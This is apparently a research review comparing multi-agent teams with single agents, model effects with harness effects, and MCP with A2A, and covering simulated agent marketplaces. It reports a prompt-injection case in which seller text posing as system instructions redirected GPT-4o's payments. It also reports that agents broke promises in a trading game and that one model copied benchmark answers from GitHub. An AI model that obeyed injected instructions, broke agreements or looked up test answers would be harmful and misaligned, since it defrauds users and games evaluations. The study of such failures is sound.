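| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

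Financial questions split naturally into parts, so one agent could read the news while another searched the filings and a third looked at the company's operations. In PlanCraft, however, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both at once. Only the third agent did necessary work.

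The change averaged −0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team. More capable models did better under every arrangement, while the number of agents had no clear effect by itself.

The token budgets of teams and single agents may not have matched completely. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents on average, but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The matching probably covered the agents' reasoning but not everything they read. The extra tokens would have favoured the teams, so they don't explain the teams' losses.

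The finance result is the best evidence here for dividing up work, but better models may since have produced much the same gain without it. Centralised teams using 2025 models scored 63.1% on the finance benchmark. A single agent running Gemini 4 Argon now scores 65.4% on its harder successor, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

### The 45% threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the properties of the model, the team and the task. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

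0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents do more harm than good.

I would not rely heavily on the exact figure. The equation accounts for only 37.3% of the variation in results held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373), and a much simpler version with four parameters accounts for 36.0%. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.236 is statistically significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not once the analysis allows for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Systems succeed more often on tasks where a single agent already does well, and this relationship remains significant after the same correction. Kim and colleagues count it as support for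 the threshold, but it doesn't show that extra agents make results worse.

The benchmarks fit the 45% threshold only loosely. Single agents scored well above it on Workbench, yet decentralised teams improved on them by 5.6%. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored below the threshold, but the success rate of centralised teams was a fifth lower than theirs.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. In a later check on web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, the equation wrongly predicted for each model that the hybrid team would be the best arrangement. The best team beat the single agent with every model, by 3 to 14 percentage points, though choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results biases the comparison in the teams' favour.

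In the paper, independent teams, which have no central check, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Checking by an orchestrator seems to help, but the amplification figure did not predict success once the equation included the other measures of coordination.

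### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found less support for using teams. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team under the same cap on thinking tokens, using four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The agents had no tools and answered questions that require combining several facts, such as which river runs through the city where a company's founder was born.

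With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, in which two agents debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged 42.6% and debating teams 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully. There were exceptions, such as debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 47.0% at 5,000 tokens on the harder of the two question sets. The ordinary single agent reached 41.9% there, and one prompted to think longer reached 45.5%.

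Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to the single agent, and M the messages that pass between the members of a team. If the team writes M using only what is in C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is intuitive. An agent that has C could always write M itself and answer from that, so having C can't put it at a disadvantage. No later agent can recover what a summary leaves out.

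With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that a team working in sequence got wrong. For 23 of these, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the context with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the context, but the team did clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences, which seems closer to what a long task does to an agent's context, the team never outperformed the single agent.

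The inequality also requires that the messages contain no information the single agent lacks. This assumption is reasonable for copies of one model that all read the same question. It fails if another agent has private data or a tool of its own, and then the theorem no longer implies that either one agent or several will do better.

### Long contexts against handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that the two camps disagree mainly because they study different bottlenecks. A single agent's context grows as it works, and a long context makes errors more likely. Fresh agents avoid this but lose information at each handoff. On short questions like Tran and Kiela's, the growing context does little harm, so handoffs lose information for almost no benefit. On a long enough task, handoffs can do more good than harm.

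Their running example is an agent that works through a ledger of 100 transactions. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. It is easiest to add up "losses", where a total loss of G means that the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G). The loss at a step with c tokens in context is

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c.

At step t, a single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so its loss is 0.007 + 0.002t. Over 100 steps this adds up to

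G = 100 × 0.007 + 0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 0.7 + 10.1 = 10.8,

and e^(−10.8) is about 0.002%.

Now suppose that 20 agents take five steps each. The first has a loss of 5 × 0.007 + 0.002 × 15 = 0.065. Every later agent also reads a 300-token note from the one before, which adds 0.0075 over its five steps, and each handoff costs 0.02 in lost information. That makes 0.0925 per agent:

G = 0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225, or a success rate of about 16%.

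Halving the handoff loss to 0.01 gives

G = 0.065 + 19 × 0.0825 = 1.6325, or about 20%.

If errors instead grow half as fast with context, the first agent's loss falls to 0.0375 and each later agent's to 0.06125, including the handoff:

G = 0.0375 + 19 × 0.06125 = 1.20125, or about 30%.

Anchan and Sen chose these parameters to be plausible and did not measure them. The calculations also assume that steps fail independently and that a single failed step makes the whole task fail. Even the finding that context matters more than handoffs depends on how finely the team divides the work, as the last column shows.

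| | One agent | 20 agents, five steps each | 100 agents, one step each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |
| Handoff loss halved | 0.002% | 20% | 13% |
| Errors grow half as fast with context | 0.4% | 30% | 7% |

When there are 99 handoffs instead of 19, making handoffs better becomes the more valuable improvement. A network of many narrow specialists would be closer to 99 handoffs than to 19.

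In this example, better infrastructure and better models are complements when gains are measured in percentage points. For the team of 20, halving the handoff loss multiplies the success rate by about 1.2 however quickly errors grow with context, so it adds more percentage points when a better model makes the starting rate higher. But a better model also reduces the need for a team. If errors didn't grow with context at all, one agent would succeed 82% of the time and the team 56%, and even a perfect handoff would only raise the team's rate to 82%.

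Both quantities depend on models as well as infrastructure. A protocol can carry a longer or more structured note, but the note's content depends on the model that writes it. A harness can also keep one agent's context short by removing old material.

### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then ran a version of this task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so an agent had to get the earlier amount from its context or from a note. In the team, a new agent took over after every five transactions.

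They first measured the two penalties separately. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. From this curve and the measured penalty of a handoff, they calculated that the team should start to outperform the single agent at about 10 transactions. The table gives the share of ledgers that passed their main test, which leaves out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

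| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team also reached the exact final balance more often at every length. The predictions used no data from the team's own runs, yet they came within nine percentage points of its results. That is impressive for such a simple model, but the predictions were not quite forecasts, because Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. They also tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the point where the advantage switches.

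The team's notes were in addition to its ordinary budget. On the shortest ledgers, the team generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent. On the longest, both generated about the same number, but the single agent had to read ten times as many as the team because it reread its growing history at every step.

An earlier pilot with the same model suggests that not all long-context failures are failures of reasoning. Adding as many as 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text barely changed how often the model got its arithmetic wrong. But the model left out the required answer line in 25.5% of replies, even though the number was usually right. Repeating the instruction next to the question might prevent many of these omissions without a second agent.

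Newer models still struggle with long tasks. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), which tests agents on workloads of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, Grok 4.6 completed 90.0% of the shortest tasks and 52.4% of the longest. More can go wrong in a longer task, so some of this drop would occur even if a longer context did no harm. The share of individual goals that Grok met fell less, from 95.5% to 73.4%.

A success rate that falls as tasks get longer isn't enough to justify dividing the work among several agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models and found that success falls geometrically with the number of steps, as if each step had the same chance of failure. In that case, a fresh agent would do no better at any step, and each handoff would lower the success rate further. Passing work between agents helps when the chance of failure rises as the context grows, or when somebody checks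 the work between steps.

### Whether better models gain less from teams

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, separated the effect of handoffs from that of splitting a task. They gave the same sequence of subtasks to one agent that kept its full history and to a team whose members saw only summaries. Across five benchmarks and three models, the team had an advantage when a short summary could hold everything the next agent needed. In a simulated household, for example, one agent had to tell the next where an object was. The team's advantage was 19.4 points with the weakest model and 2.3 with the strongest.

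Stronger models could do worse with summaries when the next agent needed many details. On travel plans that had to satisfy constraints across the whole trip, the team beat a single agent by 1.7 points with the weakest model but trailed it by 23.3 points with the strongest. This suggests that better models substitute for dividing up the work, although the strongest model tested had only 27 billion parameters.

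Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that found the opposite pattern on one task, tracking investors' transactions through long price tables. Experts designed a workflow that gave each investor separate agents for extracting figures and calculating. This workflow raised GPT-4o's score from 22.1 to 22.6, GPT-OSS-120B's from 26.1 to 36.1 and GPT-5's from 57.0 to 96.5. Six automated methods for building teams added at most 6.6 points.

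Both patterns can hold. Dividing the work may not help a weak model, because it may fail even at the small steps, and a very strong model may not need the division. Models that can do each part but not the whole would then gain the most. The audit also suggests that good ways of dividing the work are rare, since the automated methods used the same models and gained little.

In the most extreme success that Anchan and Sen discuss, Meyerson and colleagues had agents complete a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Each agent made one move, several agents voted on it, and the next agent received the exact position of every disk. A task that long is feasible only if the handoffs lose almost no information, and few business tasks have a state that can be written down so completely.

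### Teams of up to 1,024 agents

The best result with a large team comes from Microsoft Research. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, had agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code or using the internet. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6-sol and had six hours. On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose with the size of the team:

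| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

The team has no orchestrator. Each agent runs the original program to find behaviour that no agent has reproduced yet, announces what it will work on, writes the code in its own copy and merges it into a shared version. The agents also post short notes on a common board. The most useful notes record failed approaches, which keeps other agents from repeating them.

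For one program, the document converter pandoc, Zhan and colleagues used up to 1,024 agents. The share of tests passed rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The first seven doublings added an average of about 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three about 1.4 each. As the team grew, some agents began to specialise in merging other agents' code, although every agent had the same prompt apart from its number.

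This goes well beyond the nine agents that Kim and colleagues tried, and it suggests that teams can keep improving past three or four agents. But the comparison gives every team the same amount of time, and a larger team can use far more computing in that time. Measuring how much the cooperation itself adds would also require giving 128 separate agents the same total budget and keeping the best program. A user with a deadline and plenty of money benefits whether the gain comes from cooperation or from extra computing.

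Two other large projects are demonstrations more than controlled experiments. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's figures of over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens.

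According to Cursor, the whole browser was too much for one agent. Running several in parallel increased the amount of work done but didn't improve the results much, because the agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole. Fortune (2026) reports that the company eventually divided the agents into planners, workers and judges. It also switched to newer models that followed instructions more precisely, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reorganisation and how much from the models.

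### Copies on one team and agents with different owners

In Agensh, every agent has the same owner, model and goal, and can read all the others' code, so none has to find a supplier, negotiate a price or guard against cheating. The other experiments also remove these problems. All of them therefore show what agents can do together when most of the problems that registries, identity systems and payments address are absent.

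A2A keeps each agent's workspace private, so by default it wouldn't allow the constant sharing that Agensh depends on. Agensh does use MCP to deliver new notes to agents while they work. This is useful within the system, but the experiment didn't compare MCP with any other way of delivering the notes.

Agents with different owners might share fewer blind spots than copies of one model. Anchan and Sen give an example in which a model fails on 5.5% of transactions. If all its copies share a single outcome 12% of the time, even a majority vote of unlimited copies fails on about 0.7%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and whether adding more will soon stop helping.

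The little evidence from teams that mix different models isn't encouraging. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in centralised teams, accuracy was on average 12.6 points lower than with the stronger model throughout. Decentralised mixtures gained 2.0 points. Only one of the 13 mixtures combined models from different companies. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro directing copies of GPT-5 and scored 17%, among the lowest results. That result proves little, because it comes from one untuned combination on one benchmark, and the same researchers controlled both models.

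These experiments also leave out private data, which may be the best reason to use someone else's agent. A proper test of open protocols would give such data to agents with separate owners, and count the time and money spent finding, paying and checking them. It should also compare them with a single agent that can buy the same data through an MCP tool, since an owner willing to sell answers may also be willing to sell access to the data.

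## Experiments that change the interface or the harness but not the model

Adding agents to a team changes several things at once. A simpler experiment keeps the model and the task fixed and changes only the software between them. If a model scores 50% with one version of that software and 60% with another, the software accounts for the extra 10 points, apart from luck.

Researchers have varied the format in which a model sees its tools, the protocol that carries messages between agents, and the whole harness. Most of the evidence concerns harnesses, so it bears only indirectly on protocols, registries and payments. Unlike an open protocol, a harness is usually controlled by one organisation, and nobody has to find, trust or pay a stranger to use it.

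### One software task, with and without MCP

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* compares MCP with the command line on one job in a private GitHub repository. The agent had to find an open issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. It had either GitHub's official MCP server, with its 44 tools, or a shell and GitHub's command-line program. The researchers ran five models in seven harnesses, though not in every combination, and inspected the repository after each run instead of trusting the agent's report.

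In 13 cases, the same model in the same harness completed the job both with and without MCP. It used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens with MCP as without it, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the 13 ratios fell between 0.61 and 1.30, which is within the noise. Among repeats of an unchanged run, the one that used the most tokens typically used 1.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest, and in one case 5.4 times as many.

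Only the ratio of 29 is clearly outside that range. It comes from one run of a 27-billion-parameter model in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, in which the model made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens with MCP, compared with 83,000 tokens without it. A single run is little evidence about the protocol in general. MCP didn't clearly affect reliability either. Three of 19 runs failed with it and three of 19 without it, and in a later set of repeats each approach succeeded in 25 of 29 runs.

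The harness made a much larger difference. Two small harnesses, pi and Tau, which have no MCP support, completed all eight of their runs at medians of about 15,000 and 16,000 tokens respectively. When the other five harnesses also worked without an MCP server, their medians ranged from 82,000 to 411,000 tokens, at least five times as many. In one of 12 repeats, however, Tau opened a pull request without creating the branch or applying the patch.

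None of the harnesses used MCP in this comparison, so the lack of MCP support doesn't explain this saving by itself. The larger harnesses carry instructions and tools for many other kinds of work. Claude Code, for example, sent about 22,000 tokens before the job began, more than pi typically used for the whole job.

The experiment shows that agents can do this kind of work without MCP if a good command-line program exists. GitHub has one, but many company databases don't, and the experiment provides little evidence about those.

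Agents also don't always use the connection they are given. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers attached the MCP server in 21 runs but left other routes open. Six runs used only the MCP tools, six used only the shell, six used both and three called no tools at all. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference, but removing the login details for the other route worked much better. If researchers don't check which tools the agents called, they may attribute results to an MCP server that the agents ignored.

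### The same actions in two formats

GitHub's MCP server and its command-line program package their operations differently, so that experiment changed more than the format. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) removed this difference. It defined a single set of actions for each of three simulated environments (a household, an online shop and a science lab). The model saw those actions either as MCP-style tools or as text commands, and the same code checked and carried out the model's choices in both cases.

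The choice of format still affected scores, but neither format was consistently better. Across six models and three environments, text commands scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 56.7% on the household tasks with commands and 20.1% with MCP. In the online shop it did better with MCP, scoring 64.4% against 59.5% with commands. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, the gaps between the two formats in the three environments were 3.8, 0.5 and 2.2 points.

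Models sometimes fail because they choose a valid action but write it in the wrong form. Shi and colleagues built a fix that keeps the action once it has passed a check and lets the model change only how it is written. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised scores in all six settings, by 4.4 to 9.0 points with MCP and by 0.8 to 6.7 points with commands. Developers could add this fix to a harness without changing the protocol, so a low score with MCP may partly reflect how the harness handles errors.

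### One workflow built with MCP and with A2A

Developers can also connect agents through MCP by wrapping each agent as a tool. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same system, one built with MCP and the other with A2A. The system turns a plain description of, for example, a library with books and authors into a formal model from which other software can generate code. One agent drafts the model, a second checks its syntax, and a third checks its meaning against the description. A fourth coordinates them and requests another draft if either check fails.

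The A2A version took 1,898 lines of code, 51% more than the MCP version's 1,255. Each time one agent gave work to another, A2A required six coordination stages, including discovering the agent, creating a task and tracking its progress. MCP required two stages, opening a connection and calling the tool.

The extra machinery would have been more useful if the agents in this system had ever needed to ask each other for clarification. The experiment also didn't test A2A's main purpose, which is to let agents from different organisations connect easily, because one team wrote all the agents.

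Predoaia and colleagues present their work as an experience report and don't compare how well the two versions perform. Their result is about developers' effort, which is probably becoming less important. A coding agent could likely write the extra 643 lines in a few minutes, though somebody would still have to maintain them.

### Splitting a score between the model and the harness

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take both figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores of the six leading models in the standard harness.

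Some of that 9.5-point gain may not reflect competence. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them, often because the grading could reject a correct solution. It also found that one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and that the model solved only 237 of those when GitHub was blocked. A harness with web access could therefore score higher just because the model can look up the answers.

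Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 software tasks. The minimal harness couldn't retry failed calls or shorten the context. The improved harness could do both, and the full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
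|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses with very different features. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness, the variance between models would have been more than four times the variance between harnesses. They do limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength.

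On the repaired benchmark, Dan and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance and the harness 0.3%. This ratio of about nine to one is more useful than the size of either share. Both shares are small because the calculation covers individual passes and failures. Differences in task difficulty explained 32%, and nearly all the rest was unexplained variation between attempts.

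Even this ratio depends heavily on one model, Inkling. Averaged over the three harnesses, Inkling solved 88.5% of the tasks, GLM-5.3 96.2% and Kimi K3 97.1%. The latter two differ by only 0.9 points, no more than the gap between the best and worst harness for either of them.

### Why the answers differ

A larger experiment shows how much depends on the choice of models. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from participants. Automated checks of the finished work give credit for each part of a task. The table breaks down the variance of the 70 average scores, one for each pairing of model and harness, first for all ten models and then without the weakest.

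| Models included | Share due to the model | Share due to the harness | Share due to the particular pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Nine, without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Eight, also without Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The tasks and harnesses are the same in every row, yet the model's share ranges from 31% to 71%. It is lowest for the eight strongest models, whose average scores are within five points of each other. Most of the harness's 28% in that row comes from one weak harness, Nanobot. The pairing matters so much in the first row because Qwen scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot but about 60 in the other five harnesses. The last column also includes luck, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task.

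As with Bulut's leaderboard and *DeltaScience*, the answer depends on what the sample includes. The last row is probably the most relevant to someone choosing between today's best models. The first two rows better reflect a population that also includes small, cheap models.

How much the harness affects the ranking of models also depends on the task. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how closely rankings of the same models would agree across harnesses on nine benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ran from 0.15 for a web-browsing test to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and the web-browsing figure could be as high as 0.58.

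Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks and couldn't tell whether models or harnesses caused more of the overall variation; the odds were about even. Harnesses did seem to affect which tasks an agent solved, even when its total score stayed about the same. Testing the same few harnesses on more tasks would do little to settle the question. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

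Comparing harnesses by cost can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by accuracy. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but its success rates in the two harnesses differed by only 1.5 points. On Harness-Bench, the most expensive harness cost 1.6 to 12 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. More expensive harnesses didn't always score higher. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw but scored 6.6 points lower.

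Combined competence depends on cost as well as accuracy, so a study that reports only accuracy on a nearly solved benchmark would miss much of what a harness contributes.

### Whether harnesses matter less as models improve

If strong models can work around a poor harness, model strength and harness quality are partly substitutes. Harness-Bench gives some support for this. Stronger models' scores generally varied less across harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and that variation. The correlation weakens to −0.67 without Qwen and to −0.52 without Qwen and Gemma, which could easily be chance with only eight models. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since the margin of error on a difference between two harnesses was about 3.5 points in the comparisons that Yao and colleagues examined.

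Qwen's records show one way a weaker model depends on its harness. In the runs the researchers inspected, Qwen tried 68 times to call `read` or `read_file`, neither of which exists in Goose. Other models used Goose's shell to read the same kinds of files instead. But even a stronger model could not reach another company's private data unless that company provided access.

The trend disappears when only fully completed tasks count. The correlation between a model's average score and the variation in its rate of full completion was +0.16, close to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models, yet it fully completed 23% of tasks in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes.

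The two measures can diverge because a small omission barely lowers the partial credit but leaves the work unfinished. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect documents from several participants. In Hermes, it downloaded one person's revised résumé but missed a declaration that was still valid, and then sent that person an unnecessary reminder. In Goose, the same model kept both documents. A client would probably give such omissions more weight than the average score does.

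Matching the harness to the model helps a little with this problem. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on other tasks. This raised the rate of full completion by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one harness for every model, but hardly changed the average score.

Other experiments suggest that harnesses matter less for stronger models, but the pattern is uneven. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, changing the harness moved Inkling's score by 7.5 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and GLM-5.3's by 0.9. Models that already solve about 96% of tasks have little room to vary, but on the 51 hardest tasks, where they had more, the differences were still 11 tasks for Inkling, four for Kimi and one for GLM. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, however, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much more sensitive to the tool format than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter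 versions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses will still matter when models are better, because developers have redesigned their harnesses as models improved instead of removing them. This shows that developers still consider harnesses worth the effort, but the gain from each redesign could be shrinking. The paper's experiment can't settle whether harnesses matter less for stronger models, because its three models were about equally strong.

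The evidence for substitution is moderate for average scores and weak for finished work. The cost differences show no clear sign of disappearing among strong models.

### A year of progress on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents match or beat human professionals on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent scored 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

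As with the finance benchmark, both models and harnesses changed between the two dates, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise of almost 39 points. For strong models, most of the harness changes described above moved scores by less than 15 points. If the same was true here, better models would account for most of the rise. But those experiments mainly compared harnesses from the same period, and the best harness of 2026 may have a larger advantage over the best of 2025.

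Anthropic's table also lists scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the same harness with comparable settings, the choice of model alone made a difference of about 20 points. Open registries and payments between agents probably contributed little to any of these scores, because the index gives the agent a project and doesn't require it to find or hire anyone.

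A proper comparison would also need runs of the 2025 model in the 2026 harness and the 2026 model in the 2025 harness. The table lists the two reported scores alongside invented results for the two missing runs.

| | 2025 harness | 2026 harness |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 2.5% | 10% (invented) |
| 2026 model | 30% (invented) | 41.3% |

With these numbers, the newer model would add 27.5 points in the old harness and 31.3 in the new one. The newer harness would add 7.5 points to the old model and 11.3 to the new one. Models would then have contributed more than harnesses to the year's progress, but the two would still be complements.

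## Experiments with markets run by AI agents

Unlike the agents in the team and harness experiments, an agent buying in a market has to find and compare sellers, agree on a price with agents that work for somebody else, and pay. The outcome depends on the market's search, trading rules and payments as well as on each agent's skill. Researchers can separate these influences by changing either the rules or the models and keeping the other fixed.

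### A simulated market for meals and building work

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which agents act for both sides. Assistant agents shop for 100 invented customers, and service agents sell for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive order proposals and pay.

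One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The search results give only names and descriptions, so the assistant has to ask about prices and amenities. A purchase succeeds only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if everything fits and 0 otherwise, and V is the value of a successful purchase, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gains the customer $12, while paying $10 at one without live music loses $10. The sum over all purchases is consumer welfare, the experiment's main measure.

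### Losses from search and losses from the model

Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier with two kinds of search. With perfect search, each assistant received the three businesses that best matched its request. With realistic search, it wrote its own queries and paged through the results ten at a time. They compared the outcomes of both with the optimum, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all the customer's requirements.

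When an assistant falls short under perfect search, the cause is mostly the model, since the assistant already has good options. The further drop under realistic search comes from discovery, although it also depends partly on the model, which writes the queries.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum with perfect search, so most of what they lost with realistic search came from failing to find the best options. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, also did well with perfect search but much worse when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14b did badly with either kind of search. It sometimes stopped before paying or kept buying without any criteria, problems that better search wouldn't have fixed.

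A second experiment kept the realistic search but raised the number of results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The change was the same for every model, so the differences come from how each model handled the extra results.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same experiments, gives approximate scores, with an optimum of about 2,200. When the number of results rose from three to 100, GPT-4.1's score fell from 1,850 to 1,700 and Sonnet 4's fell from 1,800 to 600, partly because Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

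Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred businesses, but its score still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the assistant's context and produce poor early offers, which the assistant then accepts. Adding agents to a registry may therefore make it less useful to some models. A marketplace with a good ranking could avoid much of this loss by showing only the top few results.

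### First offers and false claims

Assistants usually accepted whichever offer arrived first. The models that bought anything chose the first of three proposals between 60% and 100% of the time. Sellers in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food or cutting their prices. The published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases per test, but the pattern is consistent across models. A market could remove the advantage of speed by releasing all offers at once, though the experiment didn't include this.

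The researchers also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or text that looked like system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o, the false instructions could redirect every payment to the dishonest seller. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b were also misled by the awards and reviews. Signed payment mandates would do little against false advertising, because the customer did authorise this kind of purchase.

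### Contracts that agents can't break

Trade is harder when one side has to deliver first and trust the other to keep a promise. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. On 60 of the 80 boards, at least one player can't reach the goal without the other's chips. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

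In the main version, a player can promise to pay for a partner's later move and then refuse. Agents broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. If the contract was written in code, software transferred the promised chips automatically. If it was in plain language, a judge model reread the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. The table gives the percentage of games in which both players reached the goal. Each model played against a copy of itself.

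| Model | No contract | Code contract | Plain-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 76 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 86 | 65 |
| Llama Maverick | 95 | 94 | 62 |
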